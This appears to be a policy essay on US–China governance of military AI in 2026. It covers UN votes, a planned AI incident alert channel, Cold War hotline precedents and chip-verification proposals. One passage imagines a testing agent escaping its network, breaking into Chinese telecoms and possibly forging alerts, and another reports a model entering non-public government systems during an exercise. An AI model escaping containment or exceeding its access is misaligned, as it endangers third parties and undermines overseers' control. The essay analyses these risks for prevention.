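Nuclear deterrence may also make MAIM's threat less credible. If American nuclear weapons discourage China from bombing targets in the United States, they presumably protect data centres there as well, and the same is true in reverse. Quiet cyberattacks are a more believable threat, but they would probably only delay a project.

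Hatz reports other common criticisms of the nuclear comparison: AI has countless civilian uses, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz still finds the comparison useful for thinking about strategy and learning from failures. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers accepted that they were vulnerable to each other. Washington and Beijing have no such shared view of AI. Until they do, MAIM is a better description of a real temptation to sabotage than of a stable balance.

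### Who stayed out of the agreements on military AI

Governments have produced several sets of principles for military AI, none legally binding. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. The first version called for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the version other states endorsed that November left this out. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, REAIM, on responsible AI in the military domain.

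| Agreement or vote | Support | Who stayed out or objected |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| US-led Political Declaration, November 2023 | Almost 60 states | China, Russia and India, among others |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | China attended but did not endorse the text; the hosts did not invite Russia |
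| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | 167 in favour | Against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 in favour | All nuclear-armed states abstained or voted against |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | United States and China |

The votes did not split along the lines of two technology blocs. The United States joined Russia and North Korea in opposing the general resolution, while most US allies supported it. The United Nations record does not list China among the opponents or the five abstainers. American policy has changed the most. The United States launched its own declaration in 2023 and supported an earlier UN resolution on military AI in 2024, but by early 2026 it had voted against the new one and declined to endorse the summit text.

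States divided more clearly over nuclear command, between those with nuclear weapons and most of those without. When a General Assembly committee first voted on that resolution, 115 states were in favour, 8 were against and 44 abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. None of the nuclear-armed states supported the final text, which RSIS (2026) found unsurprising.

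Their votes do not prove that they want machines to launch missiles. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", which covers much more than the decision to fire. Its opening lines also call the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and nuclear-armed states often object to such language. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear states still hold back.

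Talks have continued with modest results. UN members held their first meeting devoted to military AI in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). In October the UN announced a further initiative (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). Separate negotiations on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers had weakened the text, which left open whether any future rules would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

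Even a binding promise of human control would be very hard to check. An inspector could confirm that an officer sits between the warning system and the missiles, but not whether the officer would have the time or the information to overrule the software. Finding that out would require watching a realistic exercise, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival see how it would decide to launch.

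## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other when an AI system does something dangerous. If they can agree on how to run it, the channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Governments can exchange such warnings even though nobody can yet verify a promise to keep humans in control of AI.

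### From Lima to Shenzhen

US and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but no second round of talks followed while Biden was president. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

The resumed talks began alongside a trade negotiation. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during their eighth round of trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue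 on AI* (2026) reports.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Each government published its own summary instead, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments' accounts have differed more since then.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
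|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November, and a channel for "AI incidents"; humans must keep control of AI |
| Bessent's speech in New York, 10 November 2026 | The talks should cover testing before release, human judgement and a direct alert channel | State media reported the dialogue but not the channel |
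| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI | The two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese texts still use "AI". The difference would matter if officials came to read "SI incident" as covering only the most advanced models, because much simpler systems can also break into networks.

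Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists the alert channel among the main points of Bessent's speech. Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), written for the state news agency Xinhua, mentions only the dialogue. The omission may mean very little, since China had itself announced the channel in September.

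The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more widely. In a television interview the next day, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then spoke only of "major" actions and operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second wording would probably not cover a single shot by a drone that selects its own target. The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. The 2024 commitment was narrower, but both governments put it in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work.

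The governments have published only short announcements about the channel. By 17 November they had not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or how the recipient should respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent's speech gave no start date either, so there is no reason to think anyone has used it. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, still described the next round of the dialogue as planned for that month.

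### A runaway agent and a warning

A group of American and Chinese security experts has described the kind of crisis such a channel should prevent. An AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation, and Washington or Beijing would have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)).

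Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in computers. An error in the test network lets the agent reach the internet, where it breaks into a Chinese telecommunications company that also carries military traffic, and some lines fail. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to servers in Virginia, and the officers on duty know that a real war could begin the same way.

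The American company's engineers notice at 2.20 and need a rule that tells them whether to report it. The rule might require them to report any model that has entered a foreign military, power or communications network, or that they cannot stop. The threshold is hard to set. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for medical statistics during an internal exercise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If governments sent an alert for every case like that, the officers receiving them might soon stop reading closely, but an alert sent only after proof of serious damage would come too late.

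The company cannot write to Beijing, so it calls a government office that is open at all hours. The duty officer needs the authority to send a first message without waiting for the president. The message should be a form with the same numbered fields in English and Chinese: the time, the server addresses, the agent's purpose and whether anyone has stopped it. A form is quicker to complete than a letter and leaves less room for mistranslation.

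Beijing must then rule out a forgery, which could come from a hacker, another state or conceivably the agent itself. The two offices could share a secret key and attach to each message a code computed from the key and the text. If someone without the key altered the text, the code would no longer match. Serial numbers would show when someone had resent an old message, and separate equipment would keep the channel off any network the agent could reach.

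The Chinese officer acknowledges the message within minutes and passes it to the telecommunications company and military commanders. Engineers block the listed addresses and see whether the intrusion stops, while the commanders hold off on retaliating. At 3 a.m. Washington confirms that the company has shut down the agent and kept its logs.

The secret key proves who sent the message but not that it is true, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20% before it hears anything. It expects a warning within the hour in 90% of real accidents, and a false one in 30% of attacks. If a message arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

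0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08

If the hour passes in silence, it rises to

0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.64

A fairly reliable channel therefore makes silence alarming, even when it is only because a company found its error late. If attackers always sent a false message, an alert would reassure nobody. The most convincing alerts would contain information an attacker would want to withhold, such as the addresses that let Chinese engineers cut the agent off.

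In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. For this to work, companies would also have to report much faster than existing rules require. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk.

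Open models are harder still. The agent might be a Chinese model that a criminal downloaded and ran on rented servers in Brazil. Neither government would have a developer to call, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not reach the Brazilian company that could switch the servers off.

The experts also want both governments to put nuclear systems off limits and to require human control over major cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Such rules would make an alert easier to interpret, because neither side could describe an AI operation inside a nuclear command network as routine spying.

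### Why the Cold War measures worked

Lonergan considers the dialogue and the channel to be confidence-building measures, because they have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union long used such measures, with some success.

In 1962, the US government took about 12 hours to receive and decode a letter from Nikita Khrushchev offering a way to end the Cuban missile crisis. The US and Soviet governments agreed in June 1963 to link their capitals directly, and the hotline opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave leaders time to think and let each side write in its own language. Commercial machines encrypted the messages with single-use keys, so neither side had to reveal its secret ciphers. Operators tested the line every hour, and the Americans sent passages from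 writers such as Shakespeare and Mark Twain.

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. The US Navy sent aircraft towards it, and Soviet commanders could have taken them for a strike on Egypt. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain where the aircraft were going and why. But in December 1979 Leonid Brezhnev used the same hotline to give Jimmy Carter a false account of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

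The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with everyday encounters between the American and Soviet navies. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days, and by the end of that decade there were more than 100 serious incidents of all kinds a year. The agreement forbade captains to simulate attacks by aiming their weapons at the other side's ships, and gave them signals to announce what they were about to do. It set no minimum distance, because the navies could not agree on one, and it did not cover submerged submarines. Officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. Incidents became much rarer, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

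Both measures covered a narrow danger that each side feared equally, and neither required anyone to disclose a secret. The people responsible for them also used them constantly. A captain in the Mediterranean could apply the 1972 signals the same afternoon, and a hotline operator would know within an hour if the line had failed. An AI channel that nobody tests could easily be out of order when it is needed.

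*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a closer model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. Their duty officers mostly exchange routine notices in agreed formats. In 2013 the two governments extended the link between the centres to cyber incidents. The United States used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election, and received a noncommittal answer. Both crews know when two ships collide, but when software causes the damage, one side may hold most of the evidence and the other can deny everything.

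The United States and China have a weaker record of crisis communication. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get senior Chinese officials to return his calls. China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The following February, China's defence minister refused an American call about a Chinese balloon the United States had just shot down. Beijing has thus treated communication partly as a favour it can withdraw, but an emergency channel needs to stay open during disputes. At the September summit, the two governments did promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News.

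### What rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues examine three risks of joint research on AI safety: it could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared code. They find that shared protocols and verification methods may be suitable areas for cooperation. A common form for reporting incidents, for example, does not make anyone's model more powerful.

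Some testing methods are safer to share than others. American and Chinese developers could safely compare general methods for testing whether a model lies to its users or resists shutdown. Each could run the same public test on its own model and publish the score without sharing its weights. But a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus contains some of the instructions for making one. Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards also help attackers until the developer fixes the weakness. The exchange on pre-release testing that Bessent described in November could begin with general methods and exclude these detailed tests and prompts.

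Training methods that make a model follow instructions reliably are the hardest to classify. They reduce the risk of losing control of the model but also make it more useful to an army. Nuclear weapons raised the same difficulty. American warheads have electronic locks that keep them from working without a code, and everyone would be safer if all nuclear states had good locks. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration nevertheless decided not to share the technology with China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons.

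Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. Even a routine exchange could help. If both governments classified ten old incidents using the same scale, they would learn where their definitions differed before they had to apply them in a new incident.

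### Checking the chips

A limit on training advanced models would need more than good communication, because each government would want proof that the other was complying. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to provide it in 2023, which works roughly as follows:

1. Governments keep a register of advanced chips and their locations.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the weights, and it changes if they change but does not reveal them.
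3. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data and copies of the model at various stages.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, repeat parts of the training from the developer's record, and check that the results match the fingerprints.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a tenth of the chips in a data centre were working on a secret model, the chance that a random sample of 44 would include at least one of them is

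1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99

Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Beijing is some 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from Singapore to a chip in Beijing and back would take at least 30 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of Singapore. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

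The fingerprints are meant to move AI out of what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone by detecting more cheating while revealing fewer secrets. But sampling cannot find chips that are missing from the register, such as smuggled ones, and DeepSeek needed only about 2,000 chips to train V3. The owner of a registered chip also has it unsupervised for years, and a government laboratory might extract its secret key and forge the fingerprints. Even if the training is repeated honestly, the results may not match exactly, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them slightly differently.

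There is also no device that both sides trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. A feature that lets an American inspector locate a chip looks like a spying tool to its Chinese owner. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a similar problem from 1996 to 2002. They built prototypes of equipment that would confirm the presence of weapons plutonium with a yes or no while hiding the warhead's design, but they never put the system into use. This is a good reason for American and Chinese engineers to develop verification hardware together from the start, with published designs and parts that each side can test.

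Hardware checks would reveal only how much computing power went into training a model, not whether an army later used it to find mobile missile launchers.

### Three remedies for fragmentation

Balazs suggests three developments that could still reverse the division into blocs: a thaw between the United States and China, de-escalation in Ukraine, and coordination among international groups whose memberships overlap.

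Technology controls tightened in 2026 even as relations between the United States and China improved. Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and planned a fourth meeting for December in Miami. China published its draft restrictions on AI exports three weeks after Xi left Washington, and the American rule on rented chips took effect on the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent's stated aim is to "de-risk" rather than "decouple", which in practice means ordinary trade in goods such as soybeans and separation in sensitive ones such as chips. Better relations can last a long time under that policy without bringing the two technology markets closer.

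The truce of October 2025 did suspend some new controls on both sides, and Global Times reports that China's commerce ministry said the September talks had covered extending a joint trade arrangement. One year is also a short time to undo policies that took a decade to build, but so far the thaw has mostly postponed new barriers.

De-escalation in Ukraine would improve relations with Russia more than it would narrow the split between the United States and China. It might reopen some European cooperation in space. But the Wolf Amendment and Russia's lunar agreement with China both predate the full-scale invasion of 2022, and Washington justifies its chip controls mainly by China's military modernisation. A settlement would probably affect strategic stability more directly, because Russia suspended New START during the war and cited American support for Ukraine as a reason.

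Coordination among overlapping groups looks most practical in space, where neighbours can damage each other by accident. Romania and Pakistan, from opposite lunar groups, already lead the UN team on lunar consultation, and engineers made GPS and BeiDou signals work together during years of rivalry. Coordination is much less promising for chips, where the rules are meant to exclude. Washington also distrusts broad forums for AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A more modest step would be for countries that use technology from both sides, such as Singapore, to adopt the same incident form, which would at least help with the servers in Brazil.

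### Less danger without reunited markets

The Cold War suggests that rivals do not need shared markets to avoid accidents. From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a joint system of export controls against the Soviet bloc. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement worked for most of that period, even though the American and Soviet economies were far more separate than the American and Chinese economies are now. A US–China channel on AI could likewise make a crisis less dangerous while the chip controls stayed in place.

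It would reduce only some of the dangers. A government could use a message to explain a runaway agent, but not to reassure a rival that fears the other side's software will soon find all its missiles. Fragmentation would also make messages harder to judge. If Chinese engineers no longer knew how American companies tested their agents, they might find a true account of an accident absurd. American officials could be just as sceptical. In the interview in which he praised the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

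The most avoidable weakness of the AI talks is their link with trade. Treasury and commerce officials began them during tariff negotiations, perhaps because the two governments were already talking there. If the trade truce collapsed, China or the United States might suspend the AI talks along with the trade talks, just when relations were worst and a misunderstanding was most likely. The American and Soviet navies partly protected their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea from political disputes by leaving it to officers who met every year, even when their leaders were at odds. Washington and Beijing could protect the AI channel in a similar way by giving it its own duty officers, sending regular test messages, and agreeing that neither side will switch it off in protest.
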